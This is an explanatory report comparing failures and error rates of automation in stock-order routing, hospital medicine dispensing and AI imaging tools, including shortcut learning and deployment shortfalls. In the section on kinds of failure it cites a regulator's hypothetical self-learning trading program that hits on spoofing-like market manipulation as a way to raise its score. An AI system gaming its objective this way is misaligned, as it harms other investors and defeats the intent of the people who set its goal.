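# Failures of narrow AI and automation in trading, medicine dispensing and medical imaging

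## What these systems do and what counts as a failure

Narrow artificial intelligence is software built for one kind of task, such as splitting a stock order among exchanges, releasing a drug from a hospital cabinet or looking for tumours on a scan. It includes rule-based systems and learned models. In a rule-based system, a programmer writes down what the machine should do in each case. In a learned model, the programmer supplies examples, and a fitting procedure adjusts numerical weights until the model's answers come close to the right ones. Many engineers would reserve the term AI for learned models. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, use it more broadly, partly because people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes commonplace. Rule-based automation counts as AI in this broader sense when it acts without a person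 approving each step.

*Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), gives an example of how similar the two sorts of program can be. A group of traders might decide that a share that has risen more than 1% in the past ten seconds will keep rising, and make that a condition for sending a buy order. Or their firm might train a statistical formula to make the forecast from 1,000 inputs, mostly recent prices and data from the order book (the list of buy and sell orders waiting at an exchange). Both programs send the buy order with the same line of code, and only the source of the forecast differs. But anyone can read the traders' condition and say why the order went out, which is much harder with 1,000 weights. Most of the trading firms in the study were not worried by this, arguing that an algorithm's orders are what matter, however it arrives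 at them. The AFM replied that when an algorithm seems to disturb a market, somebody has to be able to explain its behaviour.

### A stock order

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares. The broker's software checks the request and passes it to a router as a parent order. No single exchange may have 10,000 shares on offer at a good price, so the router splits the purchase into child orders based on what is available, perhaps 3,000 shares from one exchange and 2,000 from another. Each exchange matches its child order with a seller and reports back. The router adds up the shares bought so far and sends more child orders until the total reaches 10,000. The count is simple, but if it fails, the router keeps buying. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order from the US securities regulator, describes a router of this design that carried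 roughly one percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

In its guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU's markets authority, ESMA, says that the rules on algorithmic trading do not cover a simple router that only chooses the exchange. They do cover a smart router that also sets the price, size or timing of an order, and a program that splits large orders into smaller ones. The rules apply even if a trader has to approve each order before it is sent, because the software has already set some of its terms. ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays.

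Most order routers run fixed rules, as Knight's did. Learned models are used more for forecasting prices. At the firms the AFM surveyed in 2022, 80 to 100 percent of the algorithms trading shares and futures had a learned component, but the actions that followed a forecast, such as sending, amending or cancelling an order, were still hard-coded. Those firms were a sample of Dutch high-frequency traders, and the AFM warns against treating them as representative. Learned models are now being used in routing too. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes learned tools that compare exchanges for brokers, and self-learning models that adjust how fast a large order reaches the market. It adds that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread.

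### A prescription

A doctor enters a prescription in an electronic system and a pharmacist reviews it. The medicine can then take one of two routes. One is multi-dose packaging, which suits people with many regular medicines. A machine holds loose tablets in canisters, drops everything a patient takes at one time into a single pouch, seals it and prints a label on it.

Many hospital wards use an automated dispensing cabinet instead, a computer-controlled set of drawers and shelves that releases medicines to nurses. Alzahrani, Aledresee and Alzahrani (2023), in *Issues Faced by Pharmacy Technicians While Maintaining Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, describe how this works at two hospitals in Riyadh with 199 cabinets between them:

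- A repackaging centre wraps each tablet or vial singly and prints a barcode on it, along with the drug's name, strength, lot number and expiry date.
- The cabinet keeps a running count of its stock and sends the pharmacy a report of what needs refilling. Technicians prepare the medicines and load them by hand.
- The nurse calls up the patient's list, which appears once a pharmacist has reviewed it, takes the dose and records how many units have gone.

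In hospitals that use barcode scanning, the nurse then scans the patient's wristband and the package at the bedside, and software compares both with the prescription. In an emergency, the nurse can take the medicine from the cabinet without the pharmacist's review, which is called an override.

Most dispensing machines don't learn from data. A cabinet reorders a drug when its count falls below a set level, and opens a drawer when a nurse makes a permitted request. These machines can still have a large effect on the people around them. Dalby, Alazab and Chaudhry (2025), in *Qualitative analysis to explore the barriers and facilitators*, interviewed staff at an English hospital trust that had just installed cabinets on two sites. Nurses queued for the machines until an add-on let them select their patients' drugs in advance from a computer in the corridor. For controlled drugs, nurses had been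 used to counting what was left after taking a dose, but now had to count before touching anything.

### A scan

Current imaging tools are models that developers fit to large numbers of scans labelled by experts as diseased or healthy. The model gives each new scan a score, for example between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the scan looks more like the diseased examples, though the score need not be a true probability. A score above a threshold, usually chosen by the manufacturer, produces a flag, which the radiologist sees as a mark on the image or a change in the order of the reading list. The radiologist then looks at the scan and writes the report. Because fitting can use any feature that helps predict the labels, a model may come to rely on one unrelated to disease, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the image (this is called shortcut learning).

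Two numbers describe how well the flags match the truth. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears:

sensitivity = diseased cases flagged ÷ all diseased cases

specificity = healthy cases cleared ÷ all healthy cases

In an imaginary batch of 1,000 scans, 50 show disease. If the model flags 45 of those 50, its sensitivity is 90 percent. If it clears 855 of the 950 healthy scans, its specificity is also 90 percent, and the other 95 are false alarms. The radiologist therefore sees 140 flags, of which 45, about one in three, are correct.

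With a lower threshold, the same model might catch 48 of the 50 diseased cases but clear only 760 of the healthy ones. Sensitivity would rise to 96 percent and specificity would fall to 80 percent. The model would correctly flag three more patients but raise 95 more false alarms. Choosing the threshold therefore requires a medical judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional tumour caught.

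The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. A model can therefore match its advertised sensitivity and specificity and still produce a much higher share of false alarms in a screening programme than in a clinic for people with symptoms, where the disease is more common.

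### Too many items to check

Trading routers and tumour detectors have little in common as software, but this report covers them together because each acts or advises at a volume and speed that people cannot check item by item. In trading, nobody reads child orders before the router sends them. In pharmacies the backlog builds more slowly. Dalby and colleagues cite 2007 research by Balka and colleagues in which cabinets produced more reports of stock discrepancies than the pharmacy team could readily handle. Imaging fits the description less neatly, since a radiologist usually does look at every scan. But the radiologist cannot retrace how the model reached its score, and a hospital that bought the tool to save time will not want a second full reading of everything the model cleared.

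People who check a machine's work look at samples, totals and exceptions, and their attention changes once the machine is usually right. Automation complacency means monitoring such a machine less closely. A technician who has inspected several hundred correct pouches looks less carefully at the next one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own judgement. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow but dismisses it because the software didn't flag it has looked carefully enough but given the missing flag too much weight. Some relaxation is sensible, since nobody can watch a reliable machine with full attention all day, but it makes people more likely to miss the rare errors their checks are meant to catch.

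### Four kinds of failure

Engineers usually define a failure as an event in which a system does not perform its expected function. Scott and Yampolskiy start from such a definition and distinguish a failure from an error, which is a standing condition that may lead to a failure. For example, a wrong stock count in a cabinet's records is an error, which leads to a failure when a nurse opens an empty drawer in an emergency.

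The definition leaves out harm from systems that do perform their expected function. Scott and Yampolskiy end up stretching it themselves, for they count software that censors social media as a failure although it has exactly its intended effect. They go on to sort failures by consequences, by human intent, by how preventable the failure was and by the stage of development at which it entered. For somebody running one of these systems, a more practical sorting is by what has to be put right:

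- Malfunction: the system does something its designers did not intend. In August 2012 Knight's router kept sending child orders for customers' orders that were already full, and the firm lost more than $460 million.
- Harm by design: the system works as intended and the result is still bad. An imaging threshold set high to spare radiologists false alarms will miss some tumours, as its designers knew it would.
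- Wrong input or wrong use: the system works, but on bad information or in a way it was not meant for. At the University of California, San Francisco, a doctor entered a dose in the wrong unit and a packaging robot faithfully filled the order for an overdose.
- Outage: the system stops or becomes unreachable. Technicians in Riyadh sometimes arrived to fill a cabinet and found it not working.

Harm by design is the hardest of these failures to recognise, because the software passes every test of whether it does what its designers specified. The AFM's 2026 study describes a hypothetical case involving self-learning trading programs. A program whose only goal is to get a good price might learn by trial and error that placing buy orders attracts other buyers, which raises the price at which it can sell. People who do this on purpose commit a form of market manipulation called spoofing, whereas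 the program would only have found a way to improve its score. The firms in the AFM's earlier survey did not use models that learn their own actions.

Wrong input can come from outside the firm. In April 2025 an account on X with about 1,100 followers posted a false claim that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 index of large US companies swung from a loss of 4.7 percent to a gain of 3.4 percent, then fell back before the White House denied the claim. The AFM presents this as trading models reacting together to an unverified report. That is plausible, but human traders read the same post, and the AFM does not separate their trades from the models' trades.

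In dispensing, wrong use often means overriding the cabinet inappropriately. Dalby and colleagues cite guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, which considers these overrides a major risk because they can lead a nurse to remove the wrong drug.

These kinds of failure can overlap. The most frequent complaint in the Riyadh study, with 27 mentions among 30 technicians, was that a cabinet's count did not match what was in the drawer. Often a nurse had taken a medicine without recording it, which is wrong use. The cabinet's refill report then relied on the wrong count and omitted the drug, so no technician brought more. Although nothing in the cabinet was broken, the result looked like an outage on the ward, where the drawer was empty and nurses emailed or telephoned the pharmacy.

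### How the harm differs between the sectors

Trading losses build up fastest. Knight's router caused its losses in about 45 minutes, and the SEC observed in its order that speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. In dispensing, one wrong tablet in one pouch affects one patient, but a canister or drawer filled with the wrong drug repeats the mistake with every dose until someone catches it. A weak imaging model harms patients one at a time, possibly for months and in every hospital that has installed it.

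Money can make up for trading losses. A firm can sell shares it bought by mistake, usually at a loss, and exchanges can cancel some plainly mistaken trades. Other investors also traded at prices that Knight's orders had moved, and some gained while others lost. A medicine dispensing mistake takes a few minutes to correct if someone catches it before the patient takes the dose, but after that doctors can only treat the effects. A false alarm on a scan may lead to a further scan or a biopsy that the patient did not need. A missed tumour may show up at the next examination, but the months of delay cannot be undone.

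People notice a runaway trading program quickly, because unwanted shares pile up in the firm's own accounts and other traders see prices jump. The cause is harder to find. Senior staff at Knight watched a position grow and could not quickly tell where it came from. Dispensing errors tend to be found by the next person to handle the medicine, such as a technician at refilling time or a nurse at the bedside, and sometimes by the patient. In imaging, the radiologist can often recognise a false alarm immediately by looking at the scan and finding nothing there. A missed case produces no alert, so if the radiologist misses it too, the first person to notice may be the patient, when symptoms appear.

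## Whether automation reduces errors overall

A hospital or a broker deciding whether to automate has to compare the machine with the people who do the job now, who also make mistakes. Ideally, researchers would assign some patients or orders to the machine at random, leave the rest to people, and count the errors in both groups the same way. Mammography has a trial of this kind. In dispensing, most researchers have counted errors before and after a hospital installed its machines. In trading, the nearest thing to an error count is what investors pay to trade. The averages mostly favour automation, with one expensive exception in mammography, but they give little information about rare, large errors.

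### Dispensing errors before and after the machines

Pharmacists at a 768-bed hospital in Kobe, Japan, picked medicines from the shelves by hand until February 2021. The hospital then bought a robot that brings the right storage bin to a slot, where a person takes out the packages and a camera or scale confirms the number. A second pharmacist checked the medicines both before and after this change. In *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems*, Takase, Masumoto and colleagues (2022) counted errors for six months before the change and for three months once support staff were running the robot. Errors that ward staff or patients found after the medicines left the pharmacy fell from 24 in 158,548 medication orders (0.015%), each order being one drug on a prescription, to 2 in 114,111 (0.002%).

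The checking pharmacists caught 324 errors in the first period and 50 in the second, many more than they missed. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer picking mistakes rather than better checking. Among the errors caught, wrong strengths fell from 83 to none and wrong drugs from 39 to one. Mistakes the robot could not prevent, such as putting the right medicine in a bag with the wrong label, stayed about as common as before.

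*The Introduction of Robotics to an Outpatient Dispensing and Medication Management Process* (Al Nemari and Waterson, 2022) reports that the error rate at a large outpatient pharmacy in Riyadh fell from 1.00% in the year before automation to 0.24% in the year after. Two robots there store whole packs and send them down chutes to nine dispensing desks. The hospital also connected the pharmacy's software to its prescribing system and stopped pharmacists from labelling packs by hand. With the old labels, a pharmacist making the final check could see the right name on the label and overlook the wrong drug underneath. The fall therefore can't be attributed to the robots alone. Waterson works for the company that makes them.

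The largest of these studies, *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), followed a 2,202-bed hospital in Taiwan for seven years while it added ward cabinets, then barcode scanning at the bedside, then pharmacy drawers that light up and unlock only for the right drug. Reported dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% of orders to 0.0038% with the cabinets and 0.0014% with the drawers. Barcode scanning made no significant difference to dispensing errors, which is unsurprising because it happens after dispensing.

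*Impact of a Hospital Information System-Integrated Automated Dispensing Cabinet on Medication Use* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a cabinet in a Korean emergency department, where reported medication errors fell from 41 in six months to 14 in the next six. The second period coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have changed both the work and the reporting. The result is more convincing because errors with medicines stocked in the cabinet fell from 13 to 2, while errors with other medicines fell only from 11 to 10. If staff had become too busy to report errors, both numbers should have fallen substantially.

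Better dispensing doesn't necessarily make the later steps safer. *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* (Tu, Shan and colleagues, 2023) reports that dispensing errors in the intensive care units of another Taiwanese hospital fell from eight to none after the hospital installed cabinets. Errors in preparing and giving the medicines rose from 17 to 22, an increase small enough to be chance. A nurse can still give a correctly dispensed drug to the wrong patient or at the wrong time.

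Whether automation reduces errors depends on the machine and the systems used with it. *Effectiveness of Pharmacy Automation Systems Versus Traditional Systems in Hospital Settings* (Shbaily, Dighriri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies and favoured automation overall. But the review includes an early chemotherapy-mixing robot in Saudi Arabia that often failed to prepare accurate doses. It also includes a Spanish comparison of several ways of distributing medicines, in which automated dispensing without electronic prescribing had the most errors.

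### How the count depends on who is looking

After automation, Riyadh's error rate was still sixteen times what Kobe's had been before it. The Kobe figure covers only errors that left the pharmacy, whereas the Riyadh figure comes from an incident reporting system and may include mistakes that staff caught in time, so the gap doesn't show that Riyadh's robots were worse than Kobe's pharmacists. In the seven-year Taiwanese study, assessors put at least 97 percent of the reported errors in the lowest severity category, "no error", which suggests that most were near misses. The change within one hospital is therefore more informative than any comparison between hospitals.

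Even within one hospital, the measured error rate depends heavily on how errors are recorded. *Systematic review of the health and societal effects of medication organisation devices* describes a study of pharmacy staff filling pill organisers, the boxes with a compartment for each time of day. Researchers who watched the work found errors in 44.7 percent of the boxes, but staff reported errors in only 5.7 percent. The researchers may have used a stricter definition, and people may make more mistakes when somebody is watching them. If a hospital changes how it records errors when it installs a machine, that change alone could shift the measured error rate by more than most of the differences above.

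Comparing error counts before and after automation can understate or overstate the improvement. Sonya Collins, writing for the American Pharmacists Association, points out that automated systems are better at counting errors as well as preventing them. If so, the later count includes mistakes that nobody would have noticed before, and the improvement is larger than it looks. But staff who trust a new machine may look less hard for its errors, which would make the improvement look too large.

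Direct observation avoids some of these problems. Cousein and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates*, followed nurses on their rounds in a French geriatric unit and compared what patients received with what doctors had prescribed. Errors fell by 53 percent after the hospital introduced a packaging robot and a dispensing cabinet. An earlier French study by Chapuis and colleagues combined observation with a comparison group. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later review, gives the study's results for two intensive care units, only one of which received a cabinet. Errors fell from 20.4 to 13.5 percent of opportunities for error in the unit with the cabinet, and from 19.3 to 18.6 percent in the other. This is better evidence than a before-and-after count, because anything that affected both units should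 have shown up in both. But most of the errors were harmless, and the cabinet did not reduce the ones that caused harm.

None of these hospitals randomly assigned patients to the machine. Automation probably still reduces picking errors, since studies found a fall in several countries and with different ways of counting errors. The studies are much weaker evidence that automation reduces harm to patients.

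### Mammography: two generations of software

Hospitals bought computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms before measuring how well it worked in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again, and early tests suggested it would help find cancers. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for it, and by 2008 radiologists were using CAD on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

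A 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered about 429,000 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection (CAD). At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. A 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* covered some 625,000 digital mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. These results answer much of the possible objection that the 2007 study tested early versions of CAD on film and that radiologists needed time to get used to them.

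The newer mammography software is a learned model, and this time researchers tested it in a randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

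Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a woman has had an all-clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 percent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

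The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was appreciably worse on interval cancers, and found that it was not. It did not prove that the software reduces them, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

The higher sensitivity also needs some unpacking. Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, so:

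with AI support: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = about 80 percent

without it: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = about 74 percent

Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screening rounds. Some of the remaining 1.2 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early may well help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women received unnecessary treatment (overdiagnosis). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. HealthDay (2026) also reports that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a bigger worry. But Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, so the balance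 of benefit and harm remains unclear.

This software probably did better than CAD partly because its image recognition was better, but the two were also tested against different baselines and used in different ways. American radiologists usually read alone, and CAD gave them extra marks to consider on every examination, most of them on healthy tissue. MASAI also used the software to choose which examinations a second radiologist would read. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using the software with radiologists, not on its own.

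### Trading costs on calm and bad days

Nobody has made a similar comparison for trading, of wrong orders per million placed by people and by programs. It would be difficult now because so little professional trading is done without algorithms. Economists have instead asked whether automation makes trading cheaper. They usually measure this by the spread, the gap between the best price at which an investor can buy a share and the best price at which they can sell it. A narrow spread means that an investor who buys a share and immediately sells it loses little.

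Cause and effect are hard to separate because trading programs prefer shares that are already cheap to trade. To get around this, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied a change at the New York Stock Exchange in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the exchange began publishing its best prices automatically instead of having clerks update them by hand. This helped algorithms much more than people, and the exchange introduced it for some shares earlier than for others. As algorithmic trading increased, spreads narrowed for large companies, but they found no clear effect for small ones. They also warned that the benefit might not hold in turbulent times, because share prices had mostly been rising and markets had been quiet during the period they studied.

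Later work suggests the warning was at least partly justified. In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Brogaard and colleagues examined sudden price jumps on the Nasdaq exchange. When a single share jumped, high-frequency traders on average took the other side of the trade, which steadied the price. But when several shares jumped together, these traders took more liquidity from the market than they supplied, which added to the pressure. In a 2017 study of the May 2010 flash crash, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices collapsed.

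Competition on speed also raises trading costs on ordinary days. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied races on the London Stock Exchange in which several firms try to trade on the same news within millionths of a second. They estimated that a market design without such races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17 percent. This is a criticism of how exchanges process orders, not an argument for returning to clerks. Overall, automation seems to have made ordinary trading cheaper, but investors can rely on it least when many prices are moving at once.

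### A lower average with a larger worst case

The percentages in the dispensing studies are so small that they are easier to picture as errors per million items (the percentage multiplied by 10,000).

| Hospital and study | What staff counted | Before, per million | After, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe, Takase and colleagues | Errors that left the pharmacy | 150 | 20 |
| Taiwan, Yu and colleagues | Reported dispensing errors | 63 | 14 |
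| Riyadh, Al Nemari and Waterson | Errors in incident reports | 10,000 | 2,400 |

A hypothetical pharmacy with Kobe's error rates packs loose tablets into daily pouches. Kobe's robot stores sealed packages, so this example does not describe that hospital. Each order supplies one patient with one tablet a day for two weeks. By hand, the pharmacy makes 150 errors per million orders, each affecting one patient. With the machine, it makes 20.

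If somebody fills one container in a dispensing machine with 500 tablets of the wrong drug, at 14 tablets per patient, and nobody notices until it is empty, about 36 patients receive the wrong drug. That brings the machine's total to 56 wrong orders in a million, almost two-thirds fewer than the 150 without it. But the worst single event now affects about 36 patients instead of one, all taking the same wrong drug in the same fortnight.

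The machine prevents 130 errors per million orders and each bad container causes 36, so about 3.6 bad containers per million orders would cancel the benefit. Kobe's second count covered 114,111 orders. At this break-even rate, a count of that size would include 0.4 bad containers on average, and about two times in three it would include none. A before-and-after study could therefore report a large fall in errors at a pharmacy where the machine had brought no overall benefit.

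Supporters of automation can rightly point out that people also make large errors. A pharmacist can put the wrong tablets in a stock bottle from which colleagues then dispense for days. When one error affects 36 patients, any of them might notice it and a single correction stops it, whereas 150 unrelated slips each have a separate cause. Machines also keep records that help trace who received what. Manual errors are happening now, and Rita Jew, president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, told Collins that hospitals aren't adopting a good deal of existing technology that could prevent them. She particularly criticized small hospitals that say they prepare too few intravenous medicines to justify the software, because staff who rarely do a task most need help with it. Automation can also free people for other safety work. In Kobe, the pharmacists' median time per prescription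 fell from 60 seconds to 23.

Critics of the averages argue that the studies are too short to catch rare events and too small to measure harm, and that automation introduces new kinds of failure. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, summarise a French study that recorded no storage errors with cabinets, against nine with ordinary ward stock, but more computer-related problems. They also note that manufacturers often cite the benefits of their cabinets and rarely mention the difficulties. Yusuff, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, types and severity of medication errors*, worry that automation gives staff a false sense of security, which would make a bad container easier to miss.

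The evidence so far favours the supporters of automation on routine picking errors, but the sceptics are right that the same studies cannot rule out a rare disaster. A hospital can estimate its worst case without waiting for a longer study, though one would help. It can work out how many patients the contents of the machine's largest container would reach, and how many of them would have swallowed a tablet before the next check that could reveal the mistake. A trading firm can likewise estimate how many orders its router could send before somebody stops it. Knight's router may well have saved its customers money on ordinary days, but those savings were spread over many investors and trades, while the loss in August 2012 fell on one firm in a single morning.

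## Testing an imaging system before it is used on patients

A hospital has to test an imaging model by running it on scans and comparing its answers with the correct ones. The model's fitted weights don't show which features of a scan it relies on, so nobody can work out its worst case the way a pharmacist can for a dispensing machine, by counting the tablets in its largest container.

The developer will already have tested the system once. Developers usually divide their labelled scans into a training set to fit the model, a tuning set to adjust its settings, and a test set, which they hold back to estimate how well the model will do on new patients. If all three sets come from the same hospitals, the test is internal, and the estimate only holds for new patients at those hospitals. An external test uses scans from hospitals that were not involved in development, and models often score lower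 on it.

### Shortcut learning

One reason for the lower score is shortcut learning, where a model relies on something other than signs of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed was the first test of whether radiology models of this kind work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network to detect pneumonia, using scans from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both.

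Each model was evaluated by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen diseased scan a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Training scans | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
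| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The highest score, 0.931 in the bottom row, is for scans from both hospitals combined. The same model scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. About a third of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred at the NIH, so a model that can tell the hospitals apart can score every Mount Sinai scan higher and usually be right. Zech and colleagues tested the effect of this alone by ranking the scans by hospital, without using the images, and got 0.861.

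A second network named the right hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image also identified the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency department scans from ward scans without error. The two departments used different makes of machine, and the hospital's archive stored one make's images with black and white reversed. The researchers only noticed this when they went through the images by hand. Even a model built for one hospital can therefore rely on clues about where a scan was taken instead of signs of disease.

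In a further experiment, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 percent overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the model had the highest internal score, 0.899, and the lowest Indiana score, 0.641.

In the study, performance fell significantly in only three of the five comparisons between internal and external tests, although Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, too few to reveal a moderate drop. Mount Sinai also labeled scans as pneumonia when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, so labeling may explain part of the difference between hospitals.

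Some shortcuts work on old scans from every hospital but don't help diagnose new patients. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube, in which case it would do well on old scans from any hospital but could miss the condition in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

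### The COVID-19 models

The COVID-19 pandemic made shortcut learning likely. Few X-rays of the disease existed, so many developers took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their negative images from another. A model could then predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a model of this kind. Their positives came from a public collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from figures in journal articles, and their negatives came from the NIH. The model did well on images held back from training in the same collections but lost half of its performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

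Researchers edited X-rays to find out what a model that detected COVID-19 from them was using. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the model's odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 about a millionfold, a much larger change than swapping random patches of the same size produced.

The researchers expected fewer problems when both positive and negative images came from the Valencia region, but a model trained on those images also performed worse elsewhere. They also found that an external test can miss a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy at the new hospitals without learning anything about lungs. To rule this out, a site has to check what changes the model's output as well as how often the output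 is correct.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave said in an account by the university's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors had a laboratory test for the virus. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, however, perhaps only for research.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. From 2,212 papers, they kept the 61 that were relevant and described their methods well enough to assess (62 in the 2021 version). They found that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Of the 61 papers, 47 reported only internal tests, and 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

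Unrepresentative data was a common problem. Several developers used X-rays of children as healthy examples and X-rays of adults as COVID-19 examples. Roberts said in a University of Cambridge statement that such a model would be useful only for telling children from adults.

The review also found leakage, where information from the test scans reaches the model during development. One team reported an external test on a public dataset without realising that it contained both of the datasets they had trained on. This is easy to do when people keep merging and renaming public collections. Leakage can also happen when a patient's X-rays are split between the training and test sets, because the model may recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker. Zech and colleagues avoided this by assigning each patient to one set. The Indiana scans had no patient identifiers, so they kept all of them for testing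 the pneumonia models.

### Images the model cannot grade

Google's model for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, had passed much better tests than the COVID-19 models. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, says Google trained it on more than 128,000 images and in 2016 reported sensitivity above 96 percent and specificity above 93 percent on two separate validation sets. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Google researchers and Thai doctors then tested a model on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of those images were clear enough to grade.

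In the clinics, many images were too poor for the system to assess. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using Google's system. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* in MIT Technology Review. Google had designed it to refuse poor images to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Several clinics also had slow internet connections, and one nurse said they had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours of a morning.

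A system that is accurate on gradable images can still leave many cases undetected. Suppose 100 people with retinopathy come to a clinic. The system rejects the images of 20 and catches 90 percent of the other 80, so it flags 72 people and misses 8. If all 20 people with rejected images attend a second appointment, the clinic finds 92 of the 100 cases, but if only half attend, it finds 82.

When the system worked, it could give a result in under ten minutes. Patients had been waiting up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading, and Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Google's team began redesigning the process with the clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study at nine Thai primary care sites, tested a system on patients as they came in. It excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, so any clinic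 using its accuracy figures would need to account for them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Similar problems occur outside imaging. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that uses patients' records to detect early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before independent researchers had published a large test. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7 percent involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two thirds of the stays with sepsis. It flagged 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of those involved sepsis.

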